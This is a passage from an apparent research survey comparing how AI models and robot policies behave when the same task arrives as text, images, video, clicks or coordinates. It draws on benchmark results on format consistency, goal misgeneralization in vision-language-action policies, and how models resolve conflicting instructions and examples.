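A model may not have used the rule it wrote down. The researchers checked by comparing each rule with the grid that came with it, and the two matched in more than 90% of cases in every setting they examined. Classifying the rules also took judgement, and when four people independently classified 192 of them, pairs agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

The human figure of 7% is less certain than the figures for the models. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those answers raises the share of unintended or wrong rules to 9%. There are no human rules for wrong answers. People also saw only images, so comparing them with models given text changes both the solver and the format. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given rows of digits might find some of the same shortcuts.

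The models' rules also vary from run to run. On 48 puzzles given three times as text, without Python, each model's success rate and overall mix of intended and unintended rules were fairly stable. But the rules from two runs of the same model on the same puzzle received the same label only 66.0% to 70.9% of the time. If a model gives an intended rule for the image of a puzzle and an unintended one for its text, the difference may reflect this variation rather than the format. The large differences in the averages are more reliable, though the researchers did not repeat the image runs. They also tested only one benchmark and left out the highest reasoning settings.

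A puzzle with one new grid is a weak test of whether a model has found the rule, as Claude's middle-colour answer shows. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles with ten new grids each. The best open-weight model they tested solved 63% of the grids on average, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. One slip is enough to fail a puzzle, so a failure doesn't prove that the model had the wrong rule. The study presented the grids only as digits, so it can't show whether the gap between text and images has closed.

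### Printed questions as text and as images

ConceptARC requires a model to see shapes and positions. Van Sprang and colleagues compared text, images and mixtures of the two, and removed most of that difficulty by using pictures of printed text. The questions in their benchmark, REST, came from existing tests of general knowledge, school science and arithmetic. The team also wrote new systems of equations that no model could have seen in training, using only digits and the letters A to E to make the equations easy to read.

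Before comparing the answers, they asked each model to copy out the text in the image. They then calculated consistency on only those questions where the model got every letter and digit right:

consistency = questions with the same answer in all three formats / all questions compared

A wrong answer counts as consistent if the model repeats it in every format. A second benchmark, REST+, used ten versions of each image, with varied font, resolution and colour.

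| Model | REST | REST+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 69.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% | 72.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.8% | 53.2% |
| Mistral-Small | 73.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.6% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.9% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 35.9% | 24.5% |
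| InternVL3-2B | 32.9% | 31.8% |
| Phi-3.5 | 19.4% | 14.1% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6% | 5.8% |

Misreading explains very little of the inconsistency in REST. When the researchers included the questions that models had copied incorrectly, no model's score fell by more than two points. The lowest scores are harder to interpret, because a weak model that guesses at an arithmetic problem will rarely make the same wrong guess three times, whatever the format.

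A second measure avoids some of this problem by leaving out questions that a model never answered correctly. Of the questions that GPT-5-mini solved in at least one format, it failed 8.7% in another. For Phi-4, the figure was 82.3%. These figures are still upper limits on the effect of format, because a small change to the wording of a typed question might also have changed some answers.

Most models did better with text. GPT-4o-mini scored 84% on the general knowledge questions as text and 77% as images, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 79% on arithmetic as text and 51% as images. But InternVL3-14B did slightly better with images on all three existing tests. On the new equations, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost the same in both formats, above 96%.

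Copying out the words in the image before answering helped some models and harmed others, so the gap between text and images does not seem to come only from needing the words in text form. GPT-4o-mini's score on the general knowledge images fell by 5 points, while Gemini's score on the arithmetic images rose by 9. Most models did better with red or yellow print than with black, although the colour contains no information about the answer. Font made little difference.

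Van Sprang and colleagues also found that models whose internal representations of matching images and words were more similar tended to be more consistent, though this doesn't show that the similarity causes the consistency.

### Pictures that give extra clues

A gap in favour of pictures can mean that the picture contains more information. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on everyday culture in 16 regions. One version of each question named something, such as a food, and asked which region it went with. The other replaced the name with "this food" and a picture. Models chose the right region 52.0% of the time from the name and 69.8% from the picture, but got both versions right only 42.2% of the time.

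The researchers gave the image generator the name of the region as well as the food, so the background could contain clues to the answer. The models scored almost the same on real photographs, which can contain similar clues. Extra clues could explain most of the gap for GPT-4o, the strongest model, which answered 31% of the questions correctly only when shown the picture and 2.5% only when given the name. Across the board, the models answered about 10% of the questions correctly only when given the name, and extra clues in the picture can't explain those cases. The models may have failed to recognise what was in the picture, or made a lucky guess from the four options.

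### What has narrowed by late 2026

All the models in these image comparisons are now at least a year old. For legible text, the gap has largely disappeared in newer models. Li and Shi (2026), in *Transcribe, Then Reason*, gave models up to 48 invented facts on a page, either as text or as an image of the text. The frontier models retrieved the facts equally well from both. When the models had to combine several facts, Claude did better with the image, and the others scored too high for a difference to show. Blurring the image lowered the scores, so the test could detect reading problems.

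Models can still use the two versions differently. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) studied passages that conflict with what a model has learned. Models could transcribe images of these passages almost perfectly, but they still used them differently from the text versions. Highlighting the answer in the image changed the results much more than changing the appearance of the whole passage.

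Models have also improved at judging scenes. On questions about real scenes in *FlowBench* (2026), such as which object is closer to another, GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2% of the time, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions that depended on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near something, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. The models and people answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is approximate.

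Many of the remaining errors are still failures of simple perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. The highest score on this stricter test was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

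Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning also helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks, as with o3 on the ConceptARC images. But the 73% doesn't measure a gap between formats, because the exam doesn't give the same question as text and as a picture. The figure also depends on how many of the questions are visual and how the researchers chose them. They built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

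Other benchmarks show similar weaknesses. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), every model tested, including GPT-6 Astra, failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of the failures of 24 models to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest were failures to infer something that the picture implied but didn't show.

Comparing formats directly requires a written version of each picture. *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) pairs every figure in a set of chemistry problems with a description of what a competent reader would extract from it. Whoever writes such a description has to decide which details matter, so a model may do better with the text partly because of that selection. In *Lost in Perception* (2026), older models given correct captions solved many, but not all, of the physics and geometry problems they had failed.

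*CueClash* (2026) separates the effect of the format from that of this extra help. Claude Opus 5.5 judged how objects were arranged in three dimensions, with 600 questions in each condition.

| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Image | 85.7% |
| Exact pixel measurements as text, no image | 86.3% |
| Coordinates on the ground as text, no image | 95.5% |
| Image and coordinates on the ground | 95.7% |

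Converting the measurements of the flat image into text made almost no difference. The ground coordinates helped much more, probably because they give each object's position in the scene directly. Distance from the camera explains only part of the gain, since adding it as text to the image raised the score to just 88.7%. Most of the ten-point gap between the image and the ground coordinates came from the additional information in the text, though a researcher who compared only those two might attribute it to the model's handling of pictures.

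## Robot policies given the same task in several formats

A robot's designers can try to reduce the gap between formats by training one policy on tasks that each come with a sentence, a picture and a video of the same goal, and penalising it for treating matching messages differently. If the training works, the robot in the mug example should behave the same way after every message, except where the messages contain different information.

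### Separate encoders and a shared space

In the simplest design, each format has its own encoder, which produces an embedding, a list of numbers of the same length for every format. A single policy network turns the embedding and the current camera view into the next movement. The network receives nothing else about the task, so if a sentence and a photograph have the same embedding, the robot treats them as the same request.

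Nothing makes separately trained encoders produce matching embeddings, so designers have to train them to do so. *Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023) describes this step for GRIF, a robot model that accepts either an instruction or a goal image. He and Myers had about 7,000 recordings of robot tasks with written instructions and 47,000 without. The recordings without instructions still supply goal images, because any state the robot reached can serve as a goal. If the embedding of a goal image is close to that of an instruction for the same task, these recordings can also help the robot follow written instructions.

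GRIF learns the alignment through contrastive training on the recordings that have both formats. An instruction usually describes a change, so He and Myers compare it with a pair of pictures, one of the starting scene and one of the goal. The loss for instruction i, known as InfoNCE, is

L_i = −log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

Here s_ij is the similarity between instruction i and the pictures from recording j. The sum runs over the matching recording and a set of non-matching recordings, called negatives. The constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is close to zero when the instruction is much more similar to its own pictures than to those of any negative.

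When He and Myers drew the negatives at random from the whole dataset, the embeddings often matched instructions to pictures of the right scene and ignored the task. For example, suppose there are 31 negatives, all from other kitchens, and the encoders recognise only the kitchen, giving a similarity of 1 for the same kitchen and 0 for any other. With τ = 0.1, the loss is log(1 + 31/e¹⁰), or about 0.001, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. If 15 of the 31 negatives come from the same kitchen, the same encoders have a loss of about log 16, or 2.8, and can reduce it only by learning to distinguish one task from another. He and Myers solved the problem this way, drawing up to half of the negatives from the same scene.

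They then tested GRIF on a real robot, with 15 tasks in three scenes, and it generalised best of the policies compared. A policy that had learned only from the recordings with instructions completed none of the tasks. Another, which shared a policy network between the formats without aligning them, followed common instructions but failed on more complex ones.

He and Myers acknowledge that their method suits instructions about what to do better than instructions about how to do it, such as "pour the water slowly". In the mug example, the clause about the laptop has the same problem. The pictures don't show the route, so the alignment loss doesn't train the text encoder to preserve the clause.

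### Six formats in MUTEX

In *MUTEX*, Shah, Martín Martín and Zhu (2023) aligned the other formats with a video of the whole task, which shows the route to the goal. Their policy accepts a video demonstration, a goal image, a short statement of the goal or step-by-step instructions, and it takes the last two as text or speech.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model receives a random selection of formats with parts hidden, and it has to predict the hidden parts while also imitating the recorded movements. A goal image can help it fill in a missing word, for example, so it learns how the formats relate. The second stage pulls the embeddings of the other five formats towards that of the video:

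L_match = Σ_m ‖f_m − f_video‖²

where f_m is the embedding of format m. The video's embedding doesn't move, because Shah and colleagues consider video the format with the most information.

When one sentence is paired with several different videos, the sentence embedding that minimises a squared-distance loss is the average of the videos' embeddings, so it reflects whichever routes were common in training. If every training video showed a mug travelling along the front edge of the desk, the embedding of "Put the mug on the shelf" might encode that route too. The sentence and the videos would then agree on a goal that included a route the person never asked for.

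Shah and colleagues collected 100 simulated tasks and 50 real ones, with 11 specifications per task in each format. They trained on eight of these specifications and tested on the other three, using all the simulated tasks and five of the real ones. The table compares MUTEX with specialist policies, each trained on a single format.

| Format | Simulation, specialist | Simulation, MUTEX | Real robot, specialist | Real robot, MUTEX |
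|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 62.0% | 63.2% | 52% | 64% |
| Goal image | 58.7% | 61.6% | 42% | 62% |
| Text, goal | 41.7% | 50.1% | 52% | 64% |
| Text, steps | 39.9% | 53.0% | 48% | 58% |
| Speech, goal | 22.3% | 40.9% | 32% | 50% |
| Speech, steps | 28.4% | 46.0% | 46% | 60% |

Training on all six formats raised average success by 10.3 points in simulation and 14.3 on the real robot. In simulation, the weakest formats gained most, so the gap between the best and worst format shrank from about 40 points to 22. Part of the remaining gap must come from how the policy processes its input. The policy did seven to nine points worse with speech than with the corresponding text, even though the speech was clean and synthetic and should have carried little information that the text did not.

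A shared policy does not always outperform a specialist. When Shah and colleagues ran both training stages at once, the shared policy succeeded with goal images 48.6% of the time, ten percentage points less than the specialist.

The MUTEX paper also counts failures in which the robot competently did the wrong task, such as picking up and placing a different object. This happened in 85 of 240 real-robot trials for the specialists and 40 of 240 for MUTEX. These counts are better evidence about inferred goals than the success rates, which also depend on how well the robot grasps things.

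Giving MUTEX several formats at once did not help. With all six, it succeeded 60.1% of the time, slightly less than with the video or the goal image alone. When the specification combined text and images, MUTEX scored 59.2%, compared with 47.0% for VIMA, an earlier system that takes prompts made of words and pictures.

The test used new wordings, pictures and object positions, but the policy had trained on the same tasks. It could therefore do well by recognising which known task a message referred to. A policy could do this in all six formats and still be unable to infer the goal of an unfamiliar task in any of them.

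### Sentences, photographs and coordinates

More recent systems accept formats that differ more in what they can express. In *OmniVLA*, Hirose, Glossop and colleagues (2025) trained a navigation policy whose destination can be a sentence, a photograph of the view from the target, a position on a map or a combination of these. They randomly left out some formats during training so that the policy wouldn't depend on whichever was most common in the data. The training data include 9,500 hours of recordings from ten kinds of platform, according to the project page. In one set of trials, the position specified where to go and a sentence specified how to get there, so the sentence could add a constraint that a position can't express.

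Shen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Multi-Modal Navigation System with One-Step World Model*, compared OmniVLA with their own system, which predicts what the camera would see along each of 32 candidate routes and chooses the route that best fits the goal. They also tested NWM, an earlier model of this kind. The success rates below come from five indoor scenes.

| System | Photograph | Sentence | Coordinates |
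|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVLA | 36.7% | 62.7% | 40.0% |
| NWM | 43.3% | 51.3% | 52.7% |
| Shen and colleagues' system | 72.7% | 69.3% | 50.0% |

Each of the three systems did best with a different format. If one format contained more useful information than the others, all three should have done better with it.

OmniVLA succeeded far more often with sentences than with photographs, and this gap is particularly hard to explain by missing information. A vision-language model wrote each sentence from a photograph of the target, so the sentence shouldn't contain anything about the destination that the photograph did not. The photograph condition also included pictures of intermediate points. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, though, because following a series of photographs is a different task from heading towards an object named in a sentence, and an error at any point in the series can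 end the run.

### Pointing

A person can also tell a robot what to do by pointing. In Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues' *DeicticVLA* (2026), the person instructs a robot arm with a sentence, a click on a tablet showing the robot's camera view, or both. A separate network outlines and tracks the clicked object, and the policy receives the outline as an extra input. When the person only clicks, the text input is always "follow visual instruction", which gives no information about the task.

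The team trained one policy on all three modes and compared it with another that learned from sentences alone. They tested both on a real robot:

| Test | Sentence-only policy | Joint policy, sentence | Joint policy, sentence and click | Joint policy, click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a block, familiar wording | 17 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Pick a block, new colours or positions | 3 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
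| Fill a bowl, familiar wording | 12 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Fill a bowl, counting from the other side | 1 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Sort toys, familiar toys | 27 of 40 | 25 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Sort toys, new kinds of toy | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

The bowl tests show that two formats can carry the same information and still lead to different behaviour. The training instructions counted bowls from the right, while the new instructions counted from the left, as in "the 2nd bowl from the left". Both that phrase and a click identify exactly one bowl, but the robot usually failed with the phrase and usually succeeded with the click.

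The sentence-only policy may have learned to count from the right whatever the instruction. With two to five bowls in a row, counting from the left and counting from the right lead to the same bowl only when it is in the middle. This happens in 2 of the 11 combinations of position and row length in the test, so such a rule would produce roughly the observed result of one success in 15 trials. A record of which bowls the robot chose would show whether it followed this rule. If the robot counted from the right after a sentence but chose correctly after a click, that would be a case of modality-specific misgeneralization.

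Joint training made the policy much worse at following familiar sentences about blocks and bowls, whereas it had helped in MUTEX. Yanagida and colleagues suggest that the second half of their training may have contained too few sentence-only examples. In simulation, removing those examples from the second half reduced success with sentences from more than 91% to 64–72%, while clicks worked as well as before.

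Yanagida and colleagues point out that clicks are a poor way to express "all the red blocks" or "any vegetable". Like goal images, clicks also don't specify which route to take.

### When the scene gives the task away

In simulation, DeicticVLA succeeded about 96% of the time both with a sentence and a click and with a click alone. When Yanagida and colleagues switched off the outline of the clicked object, the robot in click-only mode had no information about the task except what it could see. It still succeeded in 60% to 65% of trials, so the matching success rates may overstate the agreement between the two formats.

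The robot could do this because the tasks came from LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks in which the arrangement of objects often reveals what the robot has to do. A policy that ignored the specification and acted on the scene alone would have the same success rate in every format. A researcher who looked only at average success rates might conclude that the policy inferred the same goal from every format.

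Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain how training can produce such a policy. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an action a when the camera sees v and the instruction is ℓ:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(ℓ | a, v) × p(a | v) / p(ℓ | v)

If every training scene comes with only one instruction, both p(ℓ | a, v) and p(ℓ | v) are close to 1. They cancel out and leave p(a | v), the habit of doing whatever people did in scenes like this one. Lian and colleagues also state the limit in terms of information:

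I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how strongly the instruction and the action depend on each other once the scene is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is when only the scene is known. If a scene has ten equally likely tasks, that uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If it has only one task, the uncertainty is zero, and the policy can fit the training data without using the instruction.

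Lian and colleagues trained the same kind of model twice, once with instructions and once without. On 24 household tasks in the RoboCasa simulator, the model trained with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time, and the one trained without them succeeded 44.6% of the time.

They repeated the experiment on the four LIBERO suites. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on normally trained models, removing the instruction only at test time. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) used the task files to work out what information the robot needs from the instructions in each suite. The table combines the findings of all three studies.

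| LIBERO suite | What the words must supply | Trained and tested with instructions | Trained without instructions | OpenVLA-OFT, instructions removed | π0.5, instructions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The goal itself | 97.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls | 97.8% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 68.2% |
| Object | Which object to put in the basket | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
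| Long | Little | 92.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.6% |

The Goal suite has ten tasks in one scene, so a policy that picks a task at random and performs it perfectly should succeed 10% of the time. All three models without instructions scored almost exactly that. In the Spatial suite, a policy that picks one of the two bowls at random should succeed about half the time. All three models did better because the arrangement of the bowls shows which one is correct, although the task files imply that the words are necessary. Yanagida and colleagues made a harder version with bowls in all eight positions at once, so that every task starts from the same arrangement. In this version, clicks alone helped much less than they should have. Three of the four ways of giving the outline to the policy raised success by less than six points, partly because the robot often chose an identical bowl that nobody had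 clicked on.

Removing instructions from a model trained with them is a less direct measure of how much the scene reveals, because an empty instruction is unfamiliar to the model and may disrupt its behaviour. π0, an earlier version of π0.5, averaged only 18.5% without instructions, either because it relies on words or because the empty instruction disrupted its behaviour.

### Changing the instruction and keeping the scene

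A high score without instructions shows that a policy can succeed without them, but not that it ignores them when they are given. Fang and colleagues tested this with the LIBERO-CF benchmark, which keeps the scenes but gives the robot a different, feasible task in each. They recorded how often the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, how often the robot completed the new task, and how often it did the old training task instead. The table gives averages over 50 new tasks in four suites.

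| Model | Touched the right object | Did the new task | Touched the old object | Did the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeds on 97% of the standard LIBERO tasks, almost never followed the new instructions. It completed the old task nearly four times out of five, so its movements were competent.

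Difficulty alone does not explain the failures on the new tasks. In one suite, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the old task required and left the new instructions unchanged. Average success across the three models doubled from 20% to 40%, and π0.5's success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. These additional successes meet the capability condition for goal misgeneralization, because the robots could do the task once the old object was gone.

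These policies do use words to some extent. In the suite where the new targets had been background objects, π0 touched the right one in 70.9% of trials. The models trained with instructions on LIBERO's Goal suite, where ten tasks share a scene, followed those instructions almost perfectly. Whether a policy follows instructions seems to depend heavily on whether its training data required it to. GRIF's encoders had the same problem, and examples of different tasks in the same scene fixed it.

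DeicticVLA's real-robot results suggest that learned associations between scenes and movements can also override a click. When the person only clicked, the robot filled the right bowl in 8 of 15 trials with familiar tasks, and in 13 of 15 when the instruction would have been unfamiliar. Yanagida and colleagues suggest that these associations interfered with the click in the familiar tasks. The samples are small, but the robot did worse on familiar tasks, where a specification is supposed to help most.

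If the robot in the mug example had a habit of this kind, it could take the mug to the shelf whether it was given the instruction, the photograph or the film. It would pass most tests of agreement, but it would also take the mug to the shelf if the person asked for it to go in the sink.

### Making the instruction count for more

Lian and colleagues change the training. Their method, LangForce, rewards the policy when its planned action makes the instruction easier to guess than the scene alone does:

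log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

An action gets no credit if it would be equally natural under any instruction. To compute this credit, the model processes each example twice, using 64 additional learned inputs that summarise what matters for the action. Because the model reads its input in order, these inputs can reflect only the camera images when they come before the instruction, but both the images and the instruction when they come after it.

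LangForce raised success on RoboCasa from 47.8% to 52.6%. On four tasks in a simulator that looks unlike the training scenes, it raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%. On a real robot with four vegetables, it raised the number of successful trials from 71 to 97 out of 120. On blocks of a colour absent from training, it succeeded in only 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 of 30 for the standard model.

LangForce is limited by the information in its training data, as ordinary training is. If a scene in that data always comes with the same instruction, no choice of loss can show how the robot should have acted under a different one. The method can only make better use of the variation that exists. Lian and colleagues call for more training scenes in which several tasks are possible, which they describe as the more fundamental solution.

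Fang and colleagues instead adjust the robot's movements as it acts, with a method they call counterfactual action guidance. At each step, they compute one action with the instruction and one without it, and exaggerate the difference:

a = a_without + ω × (a_with − a_without)

The robot ignores the instruction when ω = 0 and acts as it normally would when ω = 1. Values above 1 strengthen whatever effect the instruction has. Suppose the scene alone would make the arm move 10 cm left towards a familiar bowl, and an instruction to take the plate on the right reduces this to 4 cm, a shift of 6 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the arm moves 1 cm left, and with ω = 3 it moves 8 cm right, towards the plate.

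Fang and colleagues used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more on the scene. Setting ω too high made the movements inaccurate. The action without an instruction can come from the same model with its text input left empty, or from a second model that never received instructions. The results for π0.5 on LIBERO-CF were:

| Method | Touched the right object | Did the new task | Did the old task |
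|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Guidance, same model | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Guidance, second model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

Even with the better version of guidance, the robot did the old task more often than the one in the instruction. On a real robot, guidance with a second model increased success by an average of 17.2 points. The training data for that test included 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and at most one of each alternative. Computing two actions took about 1.7 times as long as computing one, and the second model nearly doubled the memory required.

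A few more demonstrations helped about as much. Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 zero, one or two demonstrations of each of four alternative tasks and ran ten trials per task:

| Demonstrations of each alternative | No guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Adding a second demonstration helped slightly more than adding guidance to the first. With no demonstrations, guidance improved only one of the four tasks, and the robot failed every trial of the other three with or without it. The formula predicts this if the instruction has no useful effect on the action, because guidance then has nothing to exaggerate. Guidance would also exaggerate a misreading, so if a policy responds to "left" by moving right, a larger ω would send it further right.

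Image generators that use this kind of guidance usually learn to work without a text prompt through training that randomly removes it. When Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 this way, it touched the right object in only 9.5% of trials in one suite, down from 39.3%, apparently because practice without instructions taught it to rely on the scene. OmniVLA's training also leaves out formats at random, but this should be safer if another format still specifies the destination and if the same view can precede journeys to many different places.

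## What models do when two sources disagree about the goal

People sometimes send a system two messages that seem to call for different goals, such as an instruction and a set of examples, or a sentence and a photograph. The system then has to work out whether both can be right and, if they can't, which to follow or whether to ask for clarification.

### Apparent and real conflicts

Two messages conflict only if no way of doing the task satisfies both. Suppose a person writes "Put the mug on the shelf" and attaches a film in which a hand first moves the mug away from the shelf, along the front edge of the desk. The messages are compatible because the sentence doesn't mention a route, and the one the film supplies ends with the mug on the shelf. A robot that reads the sentence as a request for the shortest route will wrongly treat them as conflicting.

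A single goal can explain two messages that literally contradict each other. If someone writes "Never carry a mug over my laptop", but their film shows a mug passing over a closed laptop, they probably care only about open laptops. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, give an everyday example. If a speaker says "Put the kettle on" and then "I have some great biscuits", the second remark explains the request. If the speaker instead follows it with "Do we have some orange juice left?", the listener changes their mind about what the speaker wants, although the speaker has not withdrawn the request.

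Now suppose the sentence names the shelf but the photograph shows the mug on the windowsill. No placement satisfies both, so the robot should first check whether anyone has stated a priority, such as "If the photo is different, go by the note." Developers can also set priorities in advance. *Control Illusion* (2025) cites OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, which ranks a developer's messages above a user's. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) applies the same ranking to images, so that a developer's instruction should prevail over a conflicting user request whether the user typed the request or sent it as text in an image.

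If nobody has stated a priority, the robot should consider how reliable each message is. Suppose the shelf and the windowsill are equally likely beforehand, people name the wrong place in 2% of instructions, and 10% of photographs are out of date. Multiplying the likelihoods gives 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098 for the shelf and 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 for the windowsill, so the shelf has a probability of 84%. Under the block-building game's scoring, a builder should ask if its chance of being right is below 75%, so the robot should go ahead without asking. If photographs were as reliable as sentences, the probability would be 50% and the robot should ask. A robot that always trusts text, or always trusts images, will be wrong in some situations.

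Models rarely point out a conflict without prompting. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models pairs of instructions that could not both be followed. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of replies to these pairs flagged the conflict or hedged. When both instructions were in the same message, models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, although nobody had told them to prioritize it. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that telling models to ask about conflicts worked, but also made them ask when there was no conflict.

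### An instruction against a pattern of replies

Gopher's question "What's 6?" may have been a case of examples overriding a written rule. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, studied such conflicts systematically in 13 newer models. In one test, the user asks the model to translate every question into Russian, but the conversation then contains 1 to 50 replies in French, which they wrote and presented as the model's own. The researchers then ask a new question and check which language the model uses.

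Eight of the main tests involved tasks like this one, including writing code and adopting a persona. In five others, the instruction was to reply with a fixed phrase, such as "USA", when the earlier replies were all "EU". The table shows how often some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over tests with twelve different numbers of contrary replies. The last column gives the number of contrary replies at which a model first followed the instruction half the time or less.

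| Model | Fixed phrases | Tasks | Contrary replies needed, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% | 16 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 57% | 43 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 54% | 11 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 4% | 1 |

Answering in Russian is the better response, because the instruction explicitly covered every question in the conversation. A careful reader might at most add a remark about the earlier French replies. A person who keeps asking questions after 20 of those replies, without complaining, may no longer mind which language they get. A model could also mistake the French replies for examples to imitate, since developers often supply worked examples as earlier turns of a conversation.

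Some of the failures look more like copying than a mistaken inference about what the user wants. To find out why models did better on the tasks than on the fixed phrases, Camassa and Shiller gave three models two further tests. In the first, the models had to classify each question as science or humanities in a single word, and they followed the contrary replies about as easily as with the fixed phrases. In the second, they had to ignore the question and write a few sentences of facts about a set topic, and they avoided following the contrary replies at least as well as on the tasks. Variety in the replies therefore protected the models, rather than the need to think about the question. Camassa and Shiller suggest that identical replies trigger parts of the model that copy repeated text.

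The effect of reasoning supports this explanation. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in 92% of the task trials when it could reason before answering, up from 57% without reasoning. Hermes-4 improved from 4% to 60%. In some of its remaining errors, Hermes-4 reasoned correctly about the conflict but still gave the contrary answer. It had apparently understood the goal but failed to carry it out, like GPT-6 Astra in the ICLWorld runs where it stated a rule correctly and failed the task.

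The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to repeat "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" 87% of the time, but followed instructions to repeat the opposite statements only 6% of the time. For the average model, the gap was only 12 percentage points. Claude's training may act like a prior that makes some goals improbable, so that less contrary evidence can displace them.

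Asking a model which source it will follow isn't a reliable way to find out. In the trials where Camassa and Shiller asked for a prediction, Llama 3.3 followed the instruction 93% of the time but predicted that it would do so only 14% of the time. Asking also changed how some models behaved, making GPT-5.2 follow the instruction 23 percentage points more often and Claude Sonnet 4.6 27 points less often.

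Models already had this weakness in 2023, when every model in the study *Inverse Scaling* did poorly if an instruction required it to break a repeating pattern. Camassa and Shiller's experiments predate GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better.

### One contrary example

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) changed just one example in a set, which is much less evidence than a long run of contrary replies. In one task, a model has to work out a hidden arithmetic operation. It might see several examples that fit addition, such as 3 ? 4 = 7, and one that fits multiplication.

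The odd example would barely affect an ideal reader's answer. If each example follows the true rule with probability 0.9 and the other rule with probability 0.1, seven examples of addition and one of multiplication favour addition by 9⁷ / 9 = 9⁶, or more than 500,000 to one. Yet across four small models (up to eight billion parameters) and two kinds of task, one altered example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when the other seven examples were correct.

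When the altered example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the wrong answer followed that example's operation 81% of the time. The size of the drop also depended on the altered example's position in the list, although every example should count equally.

Jiao and colleagues traced the problem to two groups of attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input a model uses at each step. Heads in the early and middle layers gave too much weight to certain positions in the list. Heads in the late layers reduced their support for the correct rule when the altered example was present. Switching off a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%.

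Goworek and Dubossarsky put a single example after a written rule. They told the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse". They then gave it an unfinished sentence, such as "The cat chased the tiny gray", and measured how likely it was to end the sentence with each word. Across 870 word pairs, the rule raised the average probability of the redefined word, here "letter", from 0% to 59%.

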